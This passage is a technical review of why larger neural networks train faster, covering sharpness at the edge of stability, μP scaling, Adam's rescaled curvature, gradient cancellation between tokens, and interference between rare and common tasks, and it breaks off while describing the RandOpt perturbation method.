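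Under the neural tangent parameterisation, sharpness fell as width increased, and wider networks took longer to reach the stability limit. The best learning rate also changed with width. Under μP, networks of every width reached a sharpness close to 2/η₀ at about the same speed and stayed there, and the same learning rate was best for all of them. Noci and colleagues call this super consistency, meaning that a quantity is almost the same at every realistic width and small differences do not build up over time.

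Noci and colleagues used a network with a width of 4,096 to approximate an infinitely wide one and measured how far narrower networks differed from it. Over ten passes through the data, the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero. The loss was not super consistent, because wider networks fitted the data faster and the gap in loss grew roughly as the number of steps raised to a power above 0.6. The gap in the largest eigenvalue of the kernel K grew even faster, roughly as the square of the number of steps.

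Some of the agreement in sharpness is expected, since networks that train at the edge of stability with the same learning rate should have the same sharpness. The shared best learning rate and the speed at which the sharpness rose are separate findings. Batch size did not explain the agreement, which held with batches of 128, 256 and 512 images and when a residual network (one with skip connections) trained on all 5,000 of its images at every step.

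Noci and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer linear network explains why sharpness agrees across widths under μP. A network with N hidden neurons and D inputs has N(D + 1) weights, but D² + D + 1 numbers are enough to describe how its output and sharpness evolve, whatever the width. Under μP, N does not appear in the equations for these numbers. It affects only their random starting values, which differ from the infinite-width values by amounts that shrink as 1/√N. If training ends on the edge of stability, the sharpness must be 2/η₀ plus a correction that does not depend on width. The linear network reproduces most of the behaviour of real networks but benefits much less from width, so it explains their shared curvature better than their difference in speed.

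Depth is harder to scale than width. In Noci and colleagues' residual networks, each layer's contribution had to be divided by the square root of the depth. Without this factor, the starting sharpness grew with depth, and the best learning rate fell from 0.53 for a network with three layers to 0.068 for one with 24. With the factor, and one layer between skip connections, the sharpness followed nearly the same course at every depth. It stayed further below the limit in deeper networks, so networks of different depths can share a learning rate without reaching the edge of stability. In transformers, which have several layers between skip connections, both the sharpness and the best learning rate varied somewhat with depth.

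Wide networks became less sharp than narrow ones near the end of long runs. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness drops once a classifier is confident about most of its training examples, because the loss is flatter where predictions are confident and correct. Wider networks reached this stage earlier, and the best learning rate shifted slightly. Here the flatter landscape results from the wider network's faster progress, so it cannot explain that progress.

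### Why equal sharpness can go with unequal speed

Sharpness falls with width under the neural tangent parameterisation, but this gives little support to the geometric explanation. The landscape stays flat there because wide networks barely change their internal features. Under μP, which preserves feature learning and gives better-behaved large networks, the steepest curvature and the best learning rate stay the same as width grows. Larger stable steps therefore cannot explain why the wider networks in these experiments trained faster.

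More progress per step remains possible. On the quadratic approximation that Su and colleagues used, one step with a noise-free gradient lowers the loss by

η|G|²(1 − ½ηλdir),

where G is the gradient and λdir is the curvature along the gradient, also called the directional sharpness. Noci and colleagues measured λdir in six-layer convolutional networks under μP and found that it did not depend on width either. With the same η₀ and the same λdir, the bracket is the same at every width, and only the size of the gradient, corrected for the scaling of the learning rate, can make one network's step more productive than another's. The approximation is rough at the edge of stability, but it points to the slope of the landscape as the source of the speed-up.

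The smaller eigenvalues do vary with width. Noci and colleagues tracked several of the ten largest. The largest agreed closely across widths, but those further down differed early in training and levelled off at lower values in narrow networks. Wider networks therefore had a sharper landscape in these directions. The trace also depended on width at first, but later approached a common value.

This is the opposite of claim (a), but it could still help the wider networks. If the steepest curvature is fixed at 2/η₀ and the others rise, the condition number falls and gradient descent makes faster progress in the slower directions. In the random-features model, too, most of the improvement came from the gentlest curvature rising rather than the sharpness falling. The measurements do not confirm this explanation, since even the tenth-largest eigenvalue belongs to one of the steepest directions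 in a network with thousands or millions of weights. Noci and colleagues did not measure the gentlest curvatures or change the smaller eigenvalues separately to test whether this changed the training speed.

### Language models trained with Adam

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so the curvature that matters is the curvature after this rescaling. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the rescaled sharpness settles at

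(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

when training uses the full dataset. β₁ is the share of Adam's running average of gradients that carries over from one step to the next. With the common value of 0.9, the limit is 38/η, or 19 times as high as for plain gradient descent. The original sharpness has no such limit and can keep rising while the rescaled sharpness stays put. A comparison of raw sharpness between two language models can therefore be irrelevant to how large a step either can take.

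Noci and colleagues found that the rescaled sharpness did not depend on width in two-layer transformers trained with Adam on Wikipedia passages of only 35 tokens. Cai and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with over 3,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters.

They replaced the loss around each checkpoint with quadratic surfaces, one for each batch, and simulated training on them at a range of learning rates. Comparing the sharpness with a formula would not have been enough, because the curvature varies from batch to batch, which lowers the highest stable learning rate. They took the critical learning rate to be the lowest rate at which the simulated parameters diverged. In one case the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.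 At most checkpoints, for all the model sizes, the critical rate was close to the actual rate, so the larger models were not training further below the limit than the smaller ones.

Training left the edge of stability when the learning rate fell far enough or the batch was too small. After the early phase of training, simulations in the smallest model stayed stable at every learning rate tested with batches of 256 passages, but the edge appeared over much of training with batches of 512 or 1,024. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the critical rate, training continued but ended at a worse loss.

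Cai and colleagues also found directions in which the surface curves downwards at checkpoints throughout training, so a model in the middle of pretraining is not in a bowl-shaped region. After the warmup, the strongest downward curvature was at most a tenth of the sharpness. Even this small amount makes a quadratic model diverge at any learning rate, so they had to cancel the downward curvature before simulating. The real loss does not diverge.

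Finding the Hessian's eigenvalues takes too much computation for larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs less. The test scales the optimiser's next update up or down to find the smallest learning rate at which that one step would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is two divided by this rate. Measuring it typically takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

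Critical sharpness can be far below the true sharpness, because the gradient may have only a small component in the steepest direction. At the point x = 0.01, y = 1 in the two-parameter bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1, the gradient points mostly along y. The curvature along the gradient is about 1.7, so a single step with any learning rate below about 1.16 lowers the loss. A step with a learning rate of 1 cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.36, but it also moves x from 0.01 to −0.19, and the next such step raises the loss to about 130. Over many steps, the limit on the learning rate is still 0.1. In Kalra and colleagues' small language models, though, critical sharpness and rescaled sharpness rose and fell together.

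They applied the test to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at the beginning, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens on a more selective mix of data. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, which raised the limit. In Kalra and colleagues' own runs, the rescaled sharpness also rose when the learning rate fell, and it stayed level while the rate was constant. A small model and a large one can therefore differ in sharpness only because researchers measured them at different points in the schedule.

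Recent work on tuning also gives no sign that larger models benefit from larger steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses an optimiser that returns each weight matrix to a fixed length after every step and makes each update a fixed fraction of that length, so the learning rate sets the relative change in the weights. A base rate tuned on a model with 208 million active parameters worked at all the larger computing budgets in the paper. The learning rate scaled from it needed no adjustment for width, but it had to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the depth and one over the number of training tokens to the power 0.32. A model trained on ten times as much text therefore needs about half the learning rate. These are the best rates, not the highest stable ones, but a wider basin of the kind that claim (b) describes should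 have allowed the best rate to grow.

### The first steps of training

In language models, sharpness falls during an early phase of training, whereas in progressive sharpening it rises. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues over the first training steps. Sharpness was very low at random initialization and jumped after the first update. It then dropped steeply, while the loss along a random direction became flatter.

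They connect this to warmup, the common practice of starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over the first part of training. When they cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of warmup, at both model sizes and every peak learning rate, and the spikes were higher at higher rates. They attribute this to the learning rate rising above the stability limit before the landscape had flattened enough to allow it. If so, higher peak rates should need longer warmups, and within a certain range the best warmup length did grow in proportion to the peak rate. This pattern did not hold at the highest rate, 2⁻⁷, where the best warmup was 1,024 steps, the same as at half that rate.

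The same spikes appeared with Muon, an optimiser that Zhou and colleagues regard as more stable than Adam, and small batches without warmup made them worse. This counts against the idea that Adam's unreliable first estimates cause the spikes. But they plot raw sharpness, although their own stability analysis shows that rescaled sharpness sets the stability limit.

It is also unclear whether the rising learning rate flattens the landscape or the flattening permits the higher rate. A linear warmup of 1,024 steps lowers the stability limit about a thousandfold between its first step and its last. If training is at the edge of stability during this time, the falling limit pushes the sharpness down, which is how Kalra and colleagues describe the warmup in their runs. Zhou and colleagues argue that the landscape flattens first. Both could be true. According to Kalra and colleagues, sharpness typically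 falls early in training even when the learning rate is constant, before progressive sharpening begins. Sharpness in OLMo-2 7B also fell rapidly at first and then rose for a long time. The fall and the rise therefore do not conflict, since they happen at different stages of training.

Under the standard parameterisation, we would expect model size to matter most early in training, because the starting sharpness of the linear network grows with its width. Zhou and colleagues also trained models with 270 million and 530 million parameters. All four of their models have eight layers and differ only in width, from 512 to 1,536, so they are suitable for testing its effect. The early fall in sharpness also appeared in the larger models. But Zhou and colleagues use these runs only to confirm the pattern, and do not compare how high the sharpness peaked at each width or how quickly it fell.

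## Do larger models make more progress with each gradient step?

Larger language models usually lower their loss more per step than smaller ones, but the reason changes during training. In the first few dozen steps, the larger models have much larger gradients. Later, when all the models are improving more slowly, a larger model's improvements on some tokens are offset less by worse predictions on others. Neither effect requires a wider basin, and the first may be due in large part to how researchers scale the learning rate.

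For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ ‖Δθ‖ × ‖∇L‖ × cos(Δθ, ∇L).

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the update, ‖∇L‖ is the norm of the gradient, and the last factor is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when the update points straight downhill. The formula leaves out curvature, which matters only for larger steps. At x = y = 1 in the two-parameter bowl, the gradient is (20, 1). According to the formula, a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.001 should lower the loss by 0.401. It actually lowers the loss by 0.397, and the difference is due to curvature.

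With Adam, the three factors are linked. Roughly, Adam moves every weight by the learning rate η, against the sign of its gradient. An update to N weights then has length η√N, which grows with the size of the model even if no single weight moves further. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives the same square-root rule for a broad class of optimisers. The cosine shrinks when a few weights hold most of the gradient, which can offset the extra length. The product of the three factors is η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 0.21 in the bowl with η = 0.01.

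### An early slowdown

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare models of different sizes. The researchers trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters on web text, for about 262,000 steps of half a million tokens each. They also fitted the loss curves of two larger OLMo models. With logarithmic scales on both axes, each loss curve looks like a steep straight line followed by a much flatter one, with the bend after 3,700 to 6,000 steps.

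If the bend comes at step t and loss B, the loss at a later step T is about B × (t/T)^r, where r is the rate of improvement after the bend.

| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Later rate, r | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.0013 | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 37M | 0.00097 | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.016 | 3.40 |
| 78M | 0.00080 | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
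| 144M | 0.00068 | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 285M | 0.00057 | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472M | 0.00049 | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.00040 | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.00030 | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Before the bend, each doubling of the number of steps cuts the loss by about 11 per cent in the 14-million-parameter model and 15 per cent in the 472-million-parameter one. After the bend, a doubling cuts it by only 0.9 per cent in the smaller model and 2.4 per cent in the larger one. The larger model's loss falls faster in both phases, but most of its advantage already exists at the bend, where it is 0.89, compared with 1.08 at the end of training. The OLMo rows are less comparable because those models trained with different batch sizes and passage lengths.

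The bend may come from the loss approaching its capacity floor, rather than from a change in the training dynamics. Mircea and colleagues assumed when fitting that the loss would eventually fall to zero, but any curve that levels off at a floor also flattens on logarithmic axes. For a model with 100 million parameters, the slope of Kaplan's formula falls smoothly from 0.29 at step 1,000 to 0.02 at step 50,000. The measured bends look sharper than that, but the approach to the floor probably explains part of the slowdown.

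Two models with the same loss can also differ in ability, depending on which side of the bend they are on. OLMo 1B after its bend typically did better on benchmark tasks than OLMo 7B at the same loss before or during its own bend. So a larger model that reaches a given loss sooner has not necessarily gained the same abilities sooner.

### The first 32 steps

Most of the larger model's advantage at the bend appeared almost immediately. At step 32, the loss of the 472-million-parameter model was already 1.40 lower than that of the 14-million-parameter model. The gap then narrowed to 0.92 at step 4,096 and was 0.96 at step 8,192, about a third smaller than at step 32.

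The larger model got ahead despite using a lower learning rate. At step 32 the warmup had brought the learning rate to only 1.6 per cent of its peak, and the larger model's peak was 2.7 times lower. Its updates were still somewhat longer. If Adam moves every weight by the learning rate, 34 times as many weights make the update 5.8 times as long, and the lower learning rate reduces that to about 2.2 times. Larger models' updates also pointed less directly downhill.

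Mircea and colleagues attribute the larger models' early advantage mainly to the remaining factor, the gradient norm, which was much higher in those models at the start. After step 32 the differences in gradient norm were orders of magnitude smaller, and they reversed shortly before the bend.

### Do larger gradients mean a steeper landscape?

A larger gradient norm may reflect only the units in which a network stores its weights, as with the two rescaled tables of weights at the start. If we store each weight as a tenth of its value and multiply by ten inside the network, every gradient becomes ten times as large. According to *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), Adam more or less removes the scale of the gradient from its updates, so the stored weights move as far as before. The weights that the network uses then move ten times as far, and the formula predicts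 a tenfold larger drop in the loss. Cutting the learning rate tenfold restores the original training run exactly. In the example with identical weights, the larger gradients also gave no advantage after tuning.

Changing the width has a similar effect. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as a sum over the width of its last layer. If the numbers in that layer are about 1 in size, one Adam step at the peak learning rate can move a score by up to 0.33 in the 14-million model, which has a width of 256, and by up to 1.0 in the 472-million model, which has a width of 2,048. The larger model's function can therefore change about three times as much per step, despite its lower learning rate.

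μP removes this difference. As *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) explains, μP aims to make each step change a layer's output by the same amount at every width. Between the smallest and largest models here, it would have lowered the hidden layers' learning rate eightfold instead of 2.7-fold. μP also sets the initial weights differently. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) gives their variances as proportional to 1/n for hidden weights and 1/n² for output weights, where n is the width. The output weights scale the gradients that reach all the earlier layers, so a wide model that starts with larger output weights than this has larger gradients from the first step.

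*The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) shows that, for plain gradient descent under the standard parameterisation, the highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the network's width. So if a wide network's gradients are larger only because of its scaling rule, tuning the learning rate for each width should cancel much of its apparent advantage in progress per step.

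Experiments by Noci and colleagues suggest that wider networks keep some of their advantage after this correction. Under μP, they still fitted the data faster, but their lead grew gradually during training. In the language models of Mircea and colleagues, the larger models' lead was widest near the start and then shrank. The two studies used different networks and data, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the lead at step 32 comes from scaling rules. A direct test would train the same six models under μP and compare their losses after 32 steps.

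### Gradients that cancel

The gradient norm also depends on how well the gradients of the training examples agree. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. If two examples have gradients of length 1 at right angles, the average has a length of 0.71. If the cosine between them is −0.9, the length is 0.22, and if they point in opposite directions, it is zero.

Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, turned this into a theory of training speed. They take the inner product of the gradients for every pair of training examples, which is negative when a small step on one example raises the loss on the other. Gradient confusion is high if some of these products are strongly negative. They prove that, under a PL condition, gradient descent on one example at a time approaches the minimum exponentially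 fast until it reaches a leftover error proportional to the confusion. Lowering an already small learning rate hardly reduces this error.

They prove that, with standard random starting weights, wider networks are more likely to have low confusion and deeper ones less likely. They saw the same pattern in experiments on image classifiers. In linear networks, starting from orthogonal weight matrices removed the effect of depth. In practical networks, skip connections and batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's outputs) together reduced confusion. As with sharpness, the effect of adding parameters depends on whether they make the network wider or deeper.

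In this theory, width helps because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but this is not always the main reason a larger model trains faster. Sankararaman and colleagues fitted 100 random examples with linear models of 80 and 120 parameters, and the larger model had less confusion and converged much faster. The typical cosine between random vectors is only slightly smaller in 120 dimensions (about 0.09) than in 80 (about 0.11). The more important difference is that only the larger model has enough parameters to fit all 100 examples exactly. At the smaller model's minimum, the examples it fails to fit still have gradients, and these must add up to zero, so some of them conflict. The smaller model's confusion is therefore partly a result of having too few parameters to fit the data.

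Gradients from different examples can cancel completely even when the model's predictions cannot be improved. Suppose that token A follows a certain phrase half of the time and token B the other half. The best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each. If the model predicts this, each occurrence of A pushes the score of A up by as much as each occurrence of B pushes it down, so the gradients cancel.

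### Cancellation after the slowdown

Mircea and colleagues measured cancellation between tokens directly, using the change in each token's loss over a stretch of training:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the |changes|.

If the losses on four tokens change by −3, +2, −2 and +1, the changes add up to −2 and their absolute values add up to 8, so D = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The average absolute change is 2, but the average loss falls by only 0.5 because the increases cancel part of the decreases. In general, the size of the change in the average loss is the average absolute change times 1 − D.

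In their models, D began to rise sharply just before the bend and then approached 1. During the bend it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slows progress by only a further factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this regime zero-sum learning, because nearly every gain on some tokens comes with a loss on others. After the bend, the larger models had a lower D, which could explain their faster improvement.

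Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to each weight, comparing how strongly different tokens push it up and down, and found that average cancellation across all weights was higher in larger models. This seems to be evidence against larger models making more progress with each step, but the average doesn't show how many weights the tokens agree on. Suppose a small model has 100 weights, ten with 90 per cent cancellation and the rest with 99 per cent, and a large model has 1,000 weights, 50 with 90 per cent and the rest with 99 per cent. Average cancellation is 98.1 per cent in the small model and 98.55 per cent in the large one, yet the large model has five times as many weights on which tokens partly agree. Mircea and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models, particularly after the bend, when larger models had more weights with low cancellation.

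Computing a separate gradient for every token would take roughly a thousand times as much computation, so these results rely on an approximation. For models of up to 144 million parameters, the true values were also computed. The approximate and true values rose in the same way, but the approximation understated the cancellation.

Cancellation also depends on the optimiser, so adding parameters is not the only way to reduce it. In a 144-million-parameter model, the Muon optimiser reached the bend after 1,569 steps, compared with 5,650 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay). After the bend, however, Muon improved at a rate of only 0.011, compared with 0.043 for AdamW, and its training was unstable. AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that also keeps a longer memory of past gradients, reached a rate of 0.050 and typically had less cancellation than AdamW after the bend. Larger batches lowered the loss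 at the bend without changing the cancellation much.

### Does one batch help another?

The results above compare the loss at step t with the loss at step 2t. Results for single steps are much less favourable to larger models. Mircea and colleagues measured the effect of individual updates on the training batch and on held-out text. On the training batch, cancellation fell after the bend, and more so in larger models. On held-out text, cancellation was close to complete at all sizes well before the bend, and for a while single steps increased the held-out loss. Larger models were better at fitting the current batch, but any benefit beyond that batch appeared only over many steps. It is unclear how better fitting of individual batches leads to that wider benefit.

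Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, measured how often the gradients from two independent samples of text are misaligned. They trained 32-layer language models with widths from 512 to 3,072 and computed the gradient with respect to the activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) in the last block of layers. They counted a pair of samples as misaligned if the inner product of their average gradients was zero or negative. With one passage of 2,048 tokens in each sample, 28.5 per cent of pairs were misaligned at width 512 and 22.7 per cent at width 3,072. With eight passages in each, the figures were about 0.7 per cent and under 0.1 per cent.

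They also derive an upper limit on the misalignment rate. The limit depends on the amount of data and on how large the average gradient is compared with the variation in gradients between examples. It does not depend directly on width, so a wider model benefits only if its gradients have a higher signal-to-noise ratio, as they did in the experiments.

This advantage probably matters little in pretraining. Beyond 16 passages per sample, misalignment was close to zero at nearly all widths, and the half-million-token batches that Mircea and colleagues used would hold about 250 passages of that length. The measurements also come from trained models, so they are weak evidence about the early steps, when the larger models gained most of their lead.

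A more direct experiment added a small constant vector to the activations, in a direction chosen to lower the loss on one sample of text, and measured the loss on another sample. A shift of the same size lowered the loss by about 0.0003 in models of width 128 and by about 0.0011, over three times as much, in models of width 512. However, the models also differ in the scale of their activations, so, as before, the same shift may not be equivalent at both widths.

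Models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their gradients align. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained models to predict time series, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on language. The pretrained models had well-aligned gradients and a falling loss from the first step. In the randomly initialized models, alignment stayed near zero for 64 to 256 steps, and the loss began to fall only after that.

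### Slices through the landscape

Mircea and colleagues also tested whether curvature could explain the slowdown. At each checkpoint, they moved the model forwards and backwards along the direction of its next update and recorded the loss of each token. Around the actual update, the token losses changed almost linearly. After the bend, the correlation between the real changes and the linear prediction was close to 1, so curvature had little effect on the result of a single step.

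The landscape along the update direction became sharper leading up to the bend and much flatter afterwards. Both trends were stronger in larger models, whose landscape was also much sharper at the very start of training. So while the larger models gained most of their lead, their landscape was steeper and more sharply curved than that of the small models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models descend faster because their basin is wide and gently curved.

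After the bend, the larger models have flatter loss landscapes and make faster progress, as the geometric explanation predicts. But within each run, the landscape becomes flatter just as progress slows, which suggests that flatness in this direction is not enough to speed up training. Flatness might also be a result of learning, since the cross-entropy loss tends to be flatter for models that predict better.

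Each slice shows only one direction. As in the two-parameter bowl, the steepest directions could still limit the learning rate over many steps, even if they don't noticeably affect any single step.

### Rare tasks in small models

*Why Larger Models Learn More* offers an explanation that doesn't involve basins. Different tasks in the training data compete for a limited number of neurons, and in a small model the common tasks get them. The researchers first study a network with N neurons that must learn 32 separate prediction tasks. Each task has its own features, which are directions in the input that the answer depends on. They define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task times the strength of the feature, and prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility.

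Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the examples and a rare one 5 per cent, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four neurons uses them all for the common task. With a fifth neuron, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature, which is more useful than the common task's fifth.

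When one neuron has to serve both a common task and a rare one, training on the common task overwrites what the neuron learned about the rare task. Let θ be the angle the neuron has turned from the common task's direction towards the rare one's. Each step on the common task multiplies a small θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, 82 per cent of what the neuron learned about the rare task remains after ten common steps, and 13 per cent after a hundred. Training on the next rare example then starts almost from scratch. Adding a second neuron solves this problem because each neuron can specialise in one task.

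Common tasks also interfere less with the rare task in a wider network. A task moves the shared neurons only to the extent that the network still has something to learn from it, so the common tasks' gradients become weak once the network has mastered them. The rare task's features can then build up from one appearance to the next.

The researchers tested this by withholding the rare task for a number of steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned. Longer gaps harmed networks of all widths, but narrow ones far more.

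### Can unlimited data make up for size?

The researchers claim, partly on the basis of scaling laws, that a small model cannot learn some tasks no matter how much data it sees. By a rough calculation from the refitted Chinchilla formula, if a developer divides computation between model size and data in the most efficient way, the gap between the model's loss and the irreducible loss is 1.95 times what it would be with infinite data. A model about seven times as large as another, trained this way, would then reach a loss that the smaller one could not match even with infinite text. The researchers note that such power laws may not hold indefinitely.

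They also extended some runs of the 32-task network from 100,000 to a million steps, with fresh examples at every step. Tasks that did not fit at a given width stayed at about the loss of always predicting the average, with no late improvement. This is good evidence for the claim in that network. But there the rule of highest utility describes the best possible solution, so a narrow network that ignores rare tasks is doing as well as it can on the average loss. It could learn any of the tasks on its own, but it can hold only a limited number together.

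The evidence from language models is more limited. The researchers trained five OLMo models, labelled 4M to 4B (about 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters), on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies, from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary words and say which of two came first. In the other, each word stood for a number, and the model had to add two of them modulo 100.

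Larger models learned the tasks from examples that appeared less often. They also did better on pairs of words not in the training examples, so they had not simply memorised more. On the addition task, only the larger models that saw enough examples went from memorising answers to working out the rule. When the ordering task appeared about ten to a hundred times per batch, models of all sizes followed the same path relative to their general language loss. At about one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one by one. This pattern could produce the long tail of late-learned tokens that Wang and colleagues found.

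These runs lasted about 50,000 steps, so they cannot show what a small language model would do with unlimited text. All five models also started with the same learning rate, 0.0003, whereas Mircea and colleagues used a peak of 0.00097 for their 37-million-parameter model. The small models may therefore have learned more slowly than they could have. But a low learning rate also slows forgetting, as in the one-neuron example, so it is hard to say in which direction this biases the results.

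The gradient measurements fit the interference account, with some caveats. The researchers took the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the ordering task and compared the direction that would improve the task with the direction in which ordinary text pushed the neurons. In the 1B model, the cosine between the two averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20M model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. The researchers attribute this positive average to chance collisions, rather than to ordinary text helping the task, because the cosine varied widely from batch to batch.

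Some of this difference follows from width alone. The 20M model has a width of 192 and the 1B model a width of 2,048, so each neuron in the larger model has over ten times as many incoming weights. If the researchers compared the same number of neurons in both models, the typical cosine between unrelated directions would be about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. They measured a spread 4.5 times smaller. The extra room for directions that do not overlap may therefore explain most of the reduction in interference, without special neurons that protect the rare task.

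Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide evidence that a model's spare capacity matters as well as its size. They pretrained a small language model on a mixture of English and Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish alone while using text it had generated itself to preserve its English. This nearly eliminated forgetting as long as the model had spare capacity, but a model pretrained close to saturation lost some English for every improvement in Spanish. The difference did not come from the number of parameters, so a small model with spare capacity may have little interference.

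### Where interference and geometry predict different things

In the random-features model, conditioning and interference were two descriptions of the same matrix, so no experiment on that model could distinguish them. There are more ways to distinguish them in real training, because conditioning describes the shape of the average loss, while interference also depends on the order and content of the batches.

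Presenting one rare example in every batch gives the same average loss over the whole dataset as presenting a hundred in every hundredth batch, so the loss landscape and its basins are the same. If only the shape of that landscape mattered, the spacing should make no difference. In the spacing experiments with the OLMo models, however, larger gaps led to a higher loss on the ordering task. Something that the average landscape does not capture, such as forgetting between batches, must contribute. Geometry could still explain why the gaps harm a larger model less, for instance if wandering around a wider basin does less damage to the rare task, but this would explain reduced forgetting rather than larger stable steps.

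The accounts also differ on which tasks should benefit from size. If tasks compete for neurons, extra parameters should help rare and complex tasks most, and making a task more frequent should be able to substitute for a larger model. The OLMo runs support both predictions. If larger models have a loss landscape that is generally easier to descend, they should learn common tasks faster as well. Larger models do learn common tasks from fewer examples, and competition for neurons does not obviously explain this, since common tasks win that competition. Rare-task interference is therefore probably not the only reason larger models need fewer steps and tokens.

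If larger models make faster progress because they can take larger stable steps, their advantage should shrink when all sizes train at learning rates well below their limits. Interference should remain, since examples can conflict at any step size. The larger models' lead at step 32, early in the warmup, counts against the larger-step explanation. It is not good evidence for interference between tasks either, because the differences in cancellation that Mircea and colleagues link to faster progress appeared after the bend. The scaling of gradients and updates is a better candidate explanation for this early lead.

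Varying the batch size can help distinguish forgetting from a lack of capacity. If a small model fails at a rare task only because it forgets between examples, putting some examples in every batch should help a great deal, but if the model has no neurons to spare, it should still fail. Results from the 32-task network suggest that lack of capacity was the cause in at least one case. Its batches held 1,024 examples, so a task that made up 0.25 per cent of the data appeared two or three times in an average batch, yet the narrow networks still did not learn it.

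## Is a larger pretrained model easier to adapt because good solutions lie close by?

Random changes to the weights improve a large pretrained model more often than a small one, which suggests that good solutions lie closer to the large one. Researchers disagree about how much this explains why larger models are easier to adapt. Most of the practical gains from sampling nearby weights also appear when the weights stay fixed. The experiments also provide little evidence about how quickly a model trains from random weights.

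### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as the probability that random noise raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ are the pretrained weights, s is the score, and ε adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. They set σ to 0.001 and tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the family in which Chen and colleagues found that basins widen with size. Density rose with model size at every margin they tried. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of 500 perturbations that at least matched the original score rose from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and from 8 to 60 per cent on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

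For a smooth loss, we can work out what density depends on. Besides the average rise of ½σ² tr(H), noise moves the loss up or down by about σ|g|, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that task's loss. The share of perturbations that lower the loss by at least m is therefore roughly

δ(m) ≈ Φ(−(m + ½σ² tr(H)) / (σ|g|)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. With σ = 0.001, a trace of 1,600 and a gradient of length 1, about 21 per cent of perturbations lower the loss. The share doubles to 42 per cent if the trace falls to 400, but also if the trace stays at 1,600 and the gradient is four times as long. High density can therefore mean a flatter landscape, or it can mean that pretraining left the model on a steep slope of this particular task.

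In this approximation, density at zero margin stays below a half unless the trace is negative, yet the measured shares reach 64 per cent. Ties count as successes, and Gan and Isola let the models choose tokens partly at random, so luck affects the scores. A perturbation that changed nothing would match or beat the original score about half the time. Much of the rise from near zero to about 60 per cent may therefore occur because the perturbations ruin the smallest model and barely affect the largest. The rise at larger margins, such as five percentage points, is better evidence that improvements become more common.

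The improvements are also specific to tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. Diversity rose with model size, and perturbations that did well on one task often did badly on others. They conclude that the pretrained weights are a compromise, near the minimum of the average loss but on the slope of the loss for many individual tasks. However, the measure would also rise if noise did less general damage to larger models. General damage lowers the scores on all tasks together, which makes the rankings agree. If the noise is harmless, the rankings depend mostly on luck and so correlate less.

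### Guessing instead of descending

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which computes no gradients:

1. Draw 5,000 random perturbations with σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
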